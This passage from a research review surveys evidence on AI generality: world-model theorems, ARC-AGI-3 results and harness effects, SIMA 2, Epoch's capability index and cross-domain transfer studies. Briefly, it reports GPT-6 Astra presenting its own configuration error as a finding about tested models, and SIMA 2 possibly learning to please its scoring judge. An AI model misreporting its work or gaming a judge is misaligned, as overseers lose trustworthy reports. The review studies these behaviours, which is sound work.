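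Training aimed at a benchmark does similar damage even when no test tasks leak. Chollet points out that developers know the tasks in a standard suite in advance and can prepare for them. Adding more tasks doesn't solve this, since developers can prepare for those too. He gives the example of ANALOGY, a 1960s program that solved geometric puzzles like those in intelligence tests. In his view, the programmer had solved the puzzles in general form, and the program merely contained the solution. He argues that a fair test needs tasks new to both the system and its developers.

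This problem has grown since 2019 because developers can now create thousands of environments. Once a benchmark's format is public, a team can produce large amounts of similar practice material. A private set of questions in that format therefore tests little more than local generalisation.

A harness made for the task can also add the engineers' knowledge. If the harness for a maze game draws a map and marks the unexplored corridors, the model no longer has to keep track of where it has been. Zhang and colleagues similarly distinguish a generalisable framework from a generalisable agent. A framework is generalisable if it can produce a good agent for any domain after fine-tuning on data from that domain, but the resulting agent may still fail in every other domain.

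Testers can guard against this by using one harness for all environments and freezing it before anyone sees the held-out ones. But a poor harness can hide competence. A model that receives a blurred image of the screen will fail however general it is, so it helps to report results with both a plain harness and a good one.

The comparison with people can also mislead, depending on which human attempts are counted. Suppose people need 60 actions on their first attempt at a level and 20 after practice, and an agent needs 60 on its first attempt. Its efficiency is 100% against beginners and 33% against practised players. ARC Prize Foundation counts only a person's first run for this reason. Some people in its preview data may have played anonymously before logging in, so it planned a controlled study of more than 200 people. If the average includes only people who finished the level, the agent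 also faces a harder standard than the typical person meets.

Chollet adds that a test for both people and machines should avoid knowledge that only people acquire and requirements, such as fast reactions, that favour machines for reasons unrelated to intelligence.

### What an agent must know to reach many goals

Any test covers only a sample of tasks, so an agent could pass because the sample happened to suit it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) limits this worry by proving that an agent able to reach a rich enough set of goals in an environment must have learned a model of how that environment works. Anyone who can question the agent can recover this model from its choices, without looking at its weights.

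The proof needs several assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states. The agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities of what each action leads to never change.
- The agent has at least two actions and sees the full state. Given the same history and the same goal, it always makes the same choice.
- Each goal is a sequence of steps, or a choice between several sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence.
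- For every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best chance any agent could have. The number δ is its failure rate, and a perfect agent has δ = 0.

Suppose a robot's grip works with probability 0.7, and a researcher wants to find this number from the robot's choices. The researcher offers a goal with two alternatives. The robot can press a green button and then try the grip ten times with at most k successes, or press a red button and then try it ten times with more than k successes. The robot can't influence how often the grip works, so it should press the button for the likelier outcome. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution:

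| k | At most k successes | More than k successes | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | Red |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | Red |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | Green |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | Green |

With 10 attempts, a good agent switches from red to green between k = 6 and k = 7. Richens and colleagues estimate the probability by taking the first k at which the agent chooses "at most k", subtracting a half and dividing by the number of attempts, which gives 6.5/10 = 0.65. If the agent is perfect, this switch means the true probability is between about 0.645 and 0.742. With 100 attempts, the switch comes at k = 70 and the estimate is 0.695. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome produces a world model, a full table of how likely each action is to lead to each outcome.

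An imperfect agent may switch at a different point. If δ is 0.2, the agent may press the worse button only when that button's chance of success is at least 80% of the better one's. The table has no such case, so the switch stays where it was. If δ is 0.5, either button is acceptable at k = 6 and k = 7, so the estimate could be 0.55, 0.65 or 0.75.

In general, if p is the true probability and p̂ the estimate, the error satisfies

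|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

A goal with ten attempts has depth 21. For p = 0.7, the bound on the error is then 0.145 for a perfect agent and 0.205 for one with δ = 0.5. At depth 2,001, the perfect agent's bound falls to about 0.014. An agent that can meet the standard on long enough goals must therefore have learned an accurate model, even if it often fails.

The bound is much looser for rare events, relative to their true probability. If a fault occurs once in a thousand attempts, a depth of 21 allows an error of about 0.01, ten times the true probability. The agent could behave as if the fault never occurred and still satisfy the bound.

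### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem rules out one version of the narrow-skills hypothesis, in which an agent meets this standard on long goals using a collection of skills that contains no information about how the environment works. But nobody has shown that today's agents meet the standard in any realistic environment. It is demanding because, although the proof needs only a small set of goals and tolerates a high failure rate, the agent has to stay within that rate on every goal in the set. The guarantee no longer holds if the agent always fails at even one achievable goal.

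Richens and colleagues ran their paper's only experiment in a toy world with 20 states and 5 actions. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random exploration, then recovered each agent's world model from its choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered models fell from 0.157 to 0.034 as training increased. The method worked even though every agent failed completely on some goals. But these agents planned with an explicit world model, so the experiment tested the recovery method and didn't show that other kinds of agent develop such a model.

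The theorem also concerns many goals in one environment, while a general agent must handle many environments. Richens and colleagues argue that moving to a changed environment requires more knowledge, including knowledge of causes. Suppose that in one factory a warning light and a pump failure always occur together. An agent can plan well there without knowing which causes which, but it needs to know in a new factory where somebody has disconnected the light.

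Short-sighted agents are an exception. If every goal concerns only what happens immediately after the next action, even a perfect agent may know almost nothing about the probabilities. It needs to know that the left lever is more likely than the right one to open a door, but not whether the chances are 90% and 80% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues proved that nobody can work out any of the probabilities from such an agent's choices, so no number of one-step tests can provide this kind of evidence.

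Real agents also rarely see their whole environment. A browser agent, for example, sees a shop's web page but not its database. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to such environments and to agents that choose partly at random, as language models usually do. For these partly random agents, the proof requires a failure rate below one half. An agent that chose between the red and green buttons by tossing a coin would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, even though its choices would reveal nothing.

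Cifuentes also found simpler goals that are enough for an agent that doesn't choose at random. The researcher offers the agent a choice between a run of successes and a run of failures. With a grip that works 70% of the time, three successes in a row (34.3%) are more likely than a single failure (30%), but four in a row (24.0%) are less likely. A perfect agent would therefore switch from the successes to the failure when the run goes from three to four. From this switch, the researcher can infer that the probability is between about 0.68 and 0.72, a narrower range than ten attempts gave. With these goals, the error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n, faster than the original 1/√n.

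The extension to partly seen environments defines goals in terms of hidden states, so an agent can reach a goal without being able to tell that it has. The result fails if the goals concern only what the agent observes, because an agent that sees the same blank screen whatever happens can meet every such goal while knowing nothing of the world behind the screen. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for slowness might also break the result, because the best strategy in the proof is to move at random for as long as necessary.

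Goyal and Yadav show in *Goal-Optimal Agents Necessarily Learn Predictive World Models in POMDPs with episodic resets* that an agent that is optimal on a rich enough class of goals must have a model that predicts what it will observe. Their result adds a different assumption, that the environment can repeatedly return to its starting point. This is true of a practice copy of a website but not of a real customer's bank account.

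### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) provide contrary evidence in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They asked whether a model that predicts planetary orbits only describes the paths, as Johannes Kepler did, or has also learned the forces behind them, as Isaac Newton did.

The researchers trained a network with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems, each a sequence of positions. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on a planet. By Newton's law, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had organised its knowledge around masses and distances should learn this quickly.

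The network did badly. The researchers used software that searches for a formula to fit a set of numbers, and applied it to the network's predictions for five samples of solar systems. They got five different formulas, none of which made physical sense. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance. The same software found Newton's law in all five samples when the predictions came from a simple method with direct access to the masses, positions and velocities, so the task was possible. The network seemed to rely on separate rules of thumb for different parts of the data.

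This experiment uses a general method that Vafa and colleagues call an inductive bias probe, which tests what a model infers from very little data. They train copies of the model on many small invented tasks whose answers depend only on the true state of the world. If the model has learned that state, it should treat two histories alike when they lead to the same state and usually treat them differently when they don't.

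They also applied the probe to the board game Othello, where the state is the position of the pieces. Models trained on records of games chose a legal move more than 99% of the time, yet they did poorly on the probe. When the researchers trained a model to draw the board, it often drew one with some pieces wrong but the same legal moves as the real board. The model had kept roughly as much information about the board as its original task required.

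This partial knowledge was still useful. After training on game records, a network of the type used in most language models judged which colour had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the same network without that training. Across the five types of network in the study, those that did better on the probe also tended to learn such new tasks better. So incomplete knowledge of an environment can support some transfer, which fits an intermediate position better than it fits the pure narrow-skills hypothesis.

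Most of these networks were small and trained on only one kind of data. The researchers also ran a small test on three large language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models were given 450 positions of a planet, with the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in all three models' training data. The prompt didn't mention that the numbers were forces, so the models also had to work that out. The researchers couldn't run the full probe on these three models because of the cost, and the results are weak evidence about models released since.

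The orbit experiment and the theorem don't contradict each other. The orbit model never chose an action or pursued a goal, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. The two papers also define a world model differently. Richens and colleagues count anything that predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a network that predicts a planet's next position comes close to that. Vafa and colleagues also require the model to use the underlying state when it learns something new. An agent could meet the first definition in one environment and still not meet the second.

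To test an ordinary agent for broad competence, an evaluator could wait until it reliably handles returns at an online shop, then give it a few examples of a different problem that depends on the same hidden facts, such as predicting which orders the warehouse will send late. An agent that had learned how the shop works would need far fewer examples than one that had learned only which buttons lead to a refund.

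## How do general agents do in environments they have never seen?

The best agents now do very well in small puzzle games that come without instructions. On ARC-AGI-3, the best-known test of this kind, frontier models scored under 1% in March 2026 and close to 100% by November. The evidence from fast-moving 3D worlds is older and weaker. In late 2025, DeepMind's agent SIMA 2 could complete some tasks in video games it had never trained on but failed at many others.

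### 135 games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation hired a team of game developers to make 135 new games. According to its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), each game shows a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on a cell. The grid changes only when the player acts. The player is told only that this is a game, that the goal is to win, and how to reply, and has to work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules learned so far.

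The developers avoided letters, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go", so cultural knowledge is of little use. They also checked that the games differed from one another, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at most half as long as two separate solutions combined.

Only 25 of the games are public. The foundation uses 55 semi-private games to test commercial models and keeps another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practice on the public games should help only a little.

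Nearly 500 members of the public tried the games at a test centre in San Francisco, with about ten people per game. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt. At the launch on 25 March, ARC Prize (2026) summarised this as "Humans score 100%", which is easy to misread as meaning that every player finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, and people finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten players finished r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35.

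### How the scoring works

The score depends on action efficiency. If the median person who completed a level needed h actions and the agent needed a, the agent's score for that level is

(h / a)²

An agent scores 25% if it takes 20 actions where people take 10, and 1% if it takes 100. Agents that take fewer actions than people earn a small, capped bonus. Reasoning and tool use don't count as actions, so thinking longer before a move doesn't lower an agent's score.

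Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1 to 6, which add up to 21. An agent that completes the first three levels at human speed and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/21, or 29%. If it took twice as many actions as people did on those levels, it would score 7%. The final score is the average over all games.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games, so a score of 100% is much better than a typical person's.

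### How earlier models failed

In the public game cd82, the player must use a container of paint to reproduce a pattern shown in the top-left corner. One key rotates the container and another makes it dip or pour. The player has to turn the container to suit the pattern before applying the paint, and can discover this by pressing each key, watching what changes and comparing the result with the pattern. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game completed all six levels, though two never got past the second.

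Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0% on the game. The model had identified the key that rotates the container by its fourth step and had seen the paint pour by its sixth, but it never combined the two into a plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated the game as a simulation of falling sand or as Flood-It, a puzzle about filling a board with one colour.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* draws on 160 replays and the models' accounts of their reasoning. The most common failure, which Opus showed in cd82, was seeing what an action did without inferring the wider rule. Models also mistook new games for Tetris, Frogger or Breakout because of a slight resemblance, then wasted actions following the wrong rules.

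Sometimes a model won a level without understanding it. In the game ka59, Opus finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that clicking teleported its character. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

The two models also made different mistakes. Opus tended to settle on a theory quickly and act on it even when it was false. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but didn't commit to it. In a game based on mirrored movement, it named the mirror effect and then went back to considering Tetris, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

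GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%. These results fit the narrow-skills hypothesis well, since both models relied on games they already knew and learned very little from the new ones.

### From under 1% to 100%

Scores started to rise in July. The table combines figures from the foundation's technical report, its analysis of the spring models, and three ARC Prize pages: *Claude Opus 5* (2026), *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the running list in *Results*.

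| 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra, harness that preserves its reasoning | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.7% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.1% |
| November | GPT-6.2 | 100.0% |

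The running list gives one score per model without naming the harness. Its score for Astra came from the harness that preserves reasoning, so the November scores probably came from it too.

Many smaller models still do badly on ARC-AGI-3. In November, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 2.55%, although it had scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, the previous test in the series. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-2 consists of static puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few worked examples, and developers can generate and check millions of similar puzzles for training. The foundation suspects that such training, deliberate or not, has inflated scores on its older tests. While solving one puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the test's own code for matching numbers to colours, which the prompt had never mentioned. Differences between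 harnesses may explain part of the gap between Inkling and Sonnet, but a model can evidently do well on one supposedly unfamiliar kind of puzzle and very badly on another.

### Astra's notes

In the harness that preserves its reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model works out the rules, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more exploration than people even when it eventually won.

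Astra kept notes in its own shorthand. In one game with parts that extend and retract, it wrote the plan "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 are the colours of the parts. Other notes listed the coordinates of each control, or recorded the turn number with the player's position, direction and what it was carrying. Opus 4.7 had seen what single keys did in cd82, but Astra's notes connected such effects to the current state and to an ordered plan. The notes amount to a small world model in readable text. The theorem about goal-reaching agents would lead us to expect such a model somewhere in a sufficiently competent agent.

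Earlier models had done similar things less precisely. In July, Opus 5 turned games into algebra and wrote equations for reflections, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. When ARC Prize gave Astra a harness that let it run code, Astra went further and wrote small programs for each game. For a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, then added programs for combat and for the guards' patrols, and one that compared its predictions with what happened.

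### What the harness contributes

*Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness* (2026) points out that a harness for these games can show the model raw images, a grid of symbols, a summary of the objects or a list of what has just changed. The harness also controls the model's memory, which turned out to matter a great deal.

In July, OpenAI investigated why GPT-5.6 Sol scored so low. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest part. OpenAI changed both settings to match its own products, which keep the model's reasoning and summarise old material instead of deleting it. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text.

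Chollet accepted this kind of change. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he said developers shouldn't use harnesses built for the benchmark, but general settings available to every customer were fair. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. The Standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own general memory features.

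Astra's two sets of scores suggest that its main difficulty was remembering. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning-effort setting, even "none", but in the Standard harness it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%.

The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, and nobody has to rewrite it for a new one, so the missing 37 points didn't come from engineers solving part of the problem for the model. It is reasonable to credit Astra rather than the harness with learning the games, provided that "Astra" includes an ordinary memory. The Standard result still shows a real weakness, because a model that had fully mastered note-taking would lose much less when its notes were all it could keep. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under those conditions.

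The models improved as well. In the Standard harness, OpenAI's best score went from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

Researchers at Duke University built a harness specifically for these games, using three of the public ones to develop it. It raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a version of another game, tr87, but left it at 0% on bp35. To show how little a public score can mean, the foundation also released a harness that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

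Some recent harnesses add a more general method, in which the agent writes a program that predicts the game and uses it to plan. *Schema* (2026) reports scores of 86.1% to 99.2% on the public games, where the same models had scored 1.2% to 20.2% in the basic harness. In a separate comparison, keeping the model of the game in prose instead of a program lowered the score from 72.9% to 58.8%. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that its harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 85.1% with only 50 lines of written guidance, though the two runs had different budgets. Both results suggest that the models already had abilities that the basic harness didn't bring out. But the harness developers could see the public games, so the results are weaker evidence about unfamiliar environments than Astra's score on hidden ones.

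Adding tools and features to an agent doesn't always help. Tufa Labs won the first milestone prize in the foundation's 2026 competition with a small open model that writes and runs Python. According to ARC Prize (2026), the team found that hand-made tools made its agent worse. The third-placed entry did best with all its optional features turned off. Its author also warned that results on the public games were a poor guide to results on the hidden ones.

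### The limits of a perfect score

ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation but doesn't claim that Astra is AGI. Every game is deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same effect. Each also has fixed rules and a definite way to win. By contrast, a person starting a new job has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, and may have to decide what counts as success.

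All 135 games also share one format, public since the preview contest in July 2025, so developers have had time to train models on similar games. *Schema* notes that models whose training data ended before the benchmark's full release in March 2026 had scored at most 30% in the basic harness. This is consistent with later models having practised on similar games, though they are also better in other ways. Hidden games with different rules reduce this problem, but they can't remove the advantage of having practised exploring coloured grids. The results suggest that the best models can quickly learn new rules in a familiar type of environment. This is much more than XLand's agents managed, because their new games reused the same physics and goals.

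Compared with humans, Astra was also much less efficient with money than with actions. Its run that scored 99.9% on the 55 semi-private games cost $18,817, or about $342 a game. The foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed.

A successor will have to test something else. ARC Prize said in its report on Astra that it was exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones.

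### SIMA 2 in unfamiliar video games

An agent in ARC-AGI-3 can think for an hour before pressing a key. Most video games keep running while the player thinks, and controlling a character in three dimensions takes skill as well as understanding. DeepMind's SIMA Team tested an agent under these conditions in *SIMA 2* (2025).

The team started with Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's general model. They trained it on recordings of people playing, mixed with some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its ability to converse and reason. They added a smaller set of examples in which a larger Gemini model had written out the reasoning behind the actions, then used reinforcement learning on tasks that software could check. The agent receives the same picture as a human player and controls the game through a keyboard and mouse. Its training covered ten environments, seven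 of them commercial games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky.

In those ten environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. The time limits somewhat favored SIMA 2, since some were as short as three seconds and people did better without them. Without the game training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro at 7.0%. At least in 2025, broad knowledge of text and images didn't give a model the ability to act in a 3D world.

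The team then tried two games kept out of training. In Minecraft, SIMA 2 succeeded at least once in 26 of 50 kinds of task, while SIMA 1 succeeded in two. In ASKA, a game about building a Viking village, SIMA 2 beat SIMA 1 by more than ten percentage points. People new to these games succeeded at about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks. The team believes SIMA 2 is approaching the level of these beginners but warns against a direct comparison, partly because people usually failed by running out of time, while the agent failed by exploring poorly. People also stopped being beginners after two or three tasks.

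Neither game was entirely unfamiliar, since both involve gathering resources, crafting and fighting, as the training games do, and Gemini's pretraining data must have included a great deal about Minecraft. For settings less like the training games, the only evidence is a set of demonstrations. SIMA 2 played the first 15 to 20 minutes of The Gunk, a story-driven game with an unusual suction tool, while a person gave it instructions. It also found its way to landmarks in realistic scenes generated by Genie 3, DeepMind's model for creating interactive worlds.

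### Learning without human demonstrations

SIMA 2 could improve in a new game without more recordings of people playing. One Gemini model generated tasks, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The team then trained SIMA 2 on the scored attempts and repeated the process.

At first, the agent passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of ASKA tasks, where passing meant scoring 50 or more. After several rounds of training it passed all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played the game for hours. This shows that the agent can learn without demonstrations, but it is weak evidence of generality because the team trained and tested it on the same tasks. The same Gemini judge also guided the training and scored the results, so the agent may have learned partly how to get high scores from that judge without doing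 the tasks better.

A second experiment addresses the first problem. The team let SIMA 2 practise in city scenes made by Genie 3, then tested it in natural landscapes. It improved on most of the landscape tasks too. These tasks mainly involved finding and reaching objects, so SIMA 2 was applying what it had learned to new scenery more than to new skills.

Game training lowered SIMA 2's scores by 15.4% on a mathematics test, 19.5% on a science test and 8.4% on a programming test, relative to Gemini without that training. The team calls these losses modest. They matter more if the goal is a single model that does everything, because a company without that goal could avoid them by keeping a separate model for games.

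SIMA 2 still struggles with long tasks, precise control, complicated 3D scenes and combat. It also has a short memory, because a longer one would slow its reactions. Astra's near-perfect score depended on keeping its earlier reasoning and on a game that waited for its moves, and SIMA 2 had neither advantage. A kitchen robot would also have to act in real time, and it could break things. The team hopes to transfer SIMA 2's skills to robots but has tested them only in virtual worlds.

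## Does competence carry over from one kind of work to another?

Competence carries over, but unevenly. Models that lead on one benchmark usually do well on others, but this could be just because developers train them on many kinds of task at once. In experiments that control what models are trained on, competence carries over strongly between some skills and only a little between others. In a recent comparison on real office work, two models with nearly equal benchmark scores performed very differently.

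### The general factor

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, measured how closely models' rankings on one benchmark match their rankings on another. It used rank correlation, which is 1 if two benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median correlation was 0.79 for pairs of benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 for pairs from different categories. A model's rank on one benchmark is therefore a good guide to its rank on another, even in a different category.

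*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) found a similar pattern of positive correlations across 39 models and 14 benchmarks. It points out that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean the correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities.

Some of the correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. As Epoch AI notes, models released years apart differ on almost any task. Suppose two skills have nothing in common except that both improve with release date. If the date contributes variance T to the scores on each test, and causes specific to that test contribute variance E, the correlation between the tests is

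T / (T + E)

If T is twice E, the correlation is 0.67, about what Epoch found between categories. Two unrelated skills can therefore correlate this strongly without any transfer.

### How Epoch merges 41 tests into one scale

Few models have taken all the same tests, and new models find the old tests too easy. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by using models that took several tests to work out how hard the tests are relative to one another, and Epoch AI now includes 41 benchmarks. The expected score of a model with capability C on a test of difficulty D follows an S-shaped curve:

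expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where a sets how steeply scores on that test rise with capability.

Suppose a is 0.1 for two tests. Model A scores 50% on the easy test, so its capability equals that test's difficulty. It scores 12% on the hard test, so that test must be 20 points harder. Model B never took the easy test but scores 50% on the hard one, so its capability is 20 points above A's. The curve predicts that B would score 88% on the easy test.

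The index's units are a convention, like those of IQ. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this comparison and warns that the size of each interval depends on the statistical model's assumptions. A rise from 160 to 170 need not represent the same gain in ability as a rise from 130 to 140. In November 2026 Epoch changed how it calculates the index to estimate uncertainty better (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). That month Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it.

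### What one number leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines the variation in scores that remains after the general factor. It uses principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that explains the most variation between models, then the sum that explains the most of what is left, and so on. The first component explained about half the variation and gave every test listed a positive weight. Epoch filled in missing scores using the most similar models, which probably made the data look somewhat more one-dimensional than they were.

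The second component was much weaker and only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at operating computers and doing simulated office work but comparatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, which is why the component is called "Claudiness", and the five lowest all came from OpenAI.

Epoch describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so improving it helps with all of them. In the "contingent" world, which is close to the narrow-skills hypothesis, scores rise together only because customers want every ability and developers work on each one. Benchmark scores look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding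 agents had not made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

Later models still showed the same split. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but 164 on its index for software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, chip design and biology, but found it bad at software engineering.

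A better test would measure performance on an unusual task that no developer had trained for, and check whether it still correlated with the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what developers have trained for. For example, even the best models struggled at first with the strategy video game Slay the Spire, but within six months they were winning more than nine runs in ten at its base difficulty, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models may have become better at planning in general, or developers may have added similar games to their training.

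### Equal on the index, unequal at work

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks that Epoch's staff do. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 had roughly tied on the index, but on these tasks Astra averaged 65% and Fable scored 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task.

Epoch had published a first round of this work in October, with 11 tasks ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain that each task has a rubric of requirements that an employee's work would also have to meet. The score is the share of requirements the model meets, and 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. A model that scores 65% has still failed, because somebody has to find and fix the remaining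 faults.

The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on the tested models' output length too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphic style to work from, but it put so much information into a chart that the point was hard to see.

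In the November round, the models tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks, stick with their first attempts and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This preference could make the other faults harder to fix, since an agent that can't recognise better work has little reason to revise its own. But two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre.

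With only 11 tasks, a gap between two models could arise by chance. If the difference between Astra and Fable varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 20 points, the average difference would have a standard error of about 6 points, and a 17-point gap would be unlikely to be luck. But Epoch's tasks cover only one kind of office work. The finding that no model passed any task also depends partly on which tasks Epoch keeps. It had dropped a basic chart-making task in October because Fable 5.1 could already do it most of the time.

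In October, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 both scored 65%. In November, Anthropic's newer model scored higher, while OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, still scored 65% despite its higher place on the index. If the tasks and the grading were comparable, whatever raised GPT-6.2 Astra's benchmark scores did little to improve its performance on this work.

Freelance projects cover a wider range of jobs. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects that include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's finished project with one by a paid professional, and the agent succeeds only if its work is at least as good. The best success rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026, when Claude Fable 5 had almost twice the rate of the next model, Opus 4.8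 (Import AI, 2026). These rates look low next to rubric scores partly because a nearly acceptable project counts as a failure. Every model in Epoch's November study would have scored zero by a similar count.

### Training on one subject and testing on another

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) examined more than 20 open models tuned for reasoning. Most of the models that had improved at mathematics did not carry those gains over to other fields. Controlled training experiments can get closer to the cause.

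The training method affected how well competence carried over. The researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B, only on mathematics. Copies trained by reinforcement learning also improved at other kinds of task, while copies trained to imitate written solutions often lost general abilities. A likely reason is that imitation pushes a model towards somebody else's wording at every token, including the many tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right. Reinforcement learning selects among the model's own attempts, so it changes less of what the model already does.

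In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from a Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning on six subjects. The models improved at mathematics, programming and science even when they trained on other subjects. They made large gains in logic puzzles, simulation and questions about tables only when they trained on those subjects. The researchers connect this to pretraining, which covers the first three subjects far more thoroughly. On this account, training on other subjects mostly helps a model use what it already knows.

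This is a problem for Ngo's argument that general agents will first become able to do jobs with scarce data by generalising. If few training examples exist because a job is rare or private, the internet probably describes it poorly too, so the model would have less knowledge for practice on other tasks to bring out. Running a company is an intermediate case, since few people do it but many write about it.

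Both studies mainly tested problems with a single written answer. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) instead studied transfer in agents, training them by reinforcement learning in some environments and testing them in others. Superficial similarity between environments predicted transfer poorly. Practice at Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a grid, helped more with a text-based science laboratory than practice at household chores did, even though the chores look more realistic and, like the laboratory, are presented in text.

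Two properties of the training environment predicted transfer better: how much information the agent had to sort through at each step, and how much planning the task required. Adding irrelevant details to the observations made agents more robust in new environments, presumably because they had to learn which details mattered. Reasoning step by step during training also helped agents keep their abilities in other environments, even when it didn't improve their performance in the training environment.

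The models were small and the environments simple by the standards of late 2026, but the results suggest that a developer could get more transfer from the same number of environments by choosing them well. The results are also consistent with SIMA 2's game training, which began with imitation and lowered the model's scores in mathematics and science.

### Kimi without the hacking lessons

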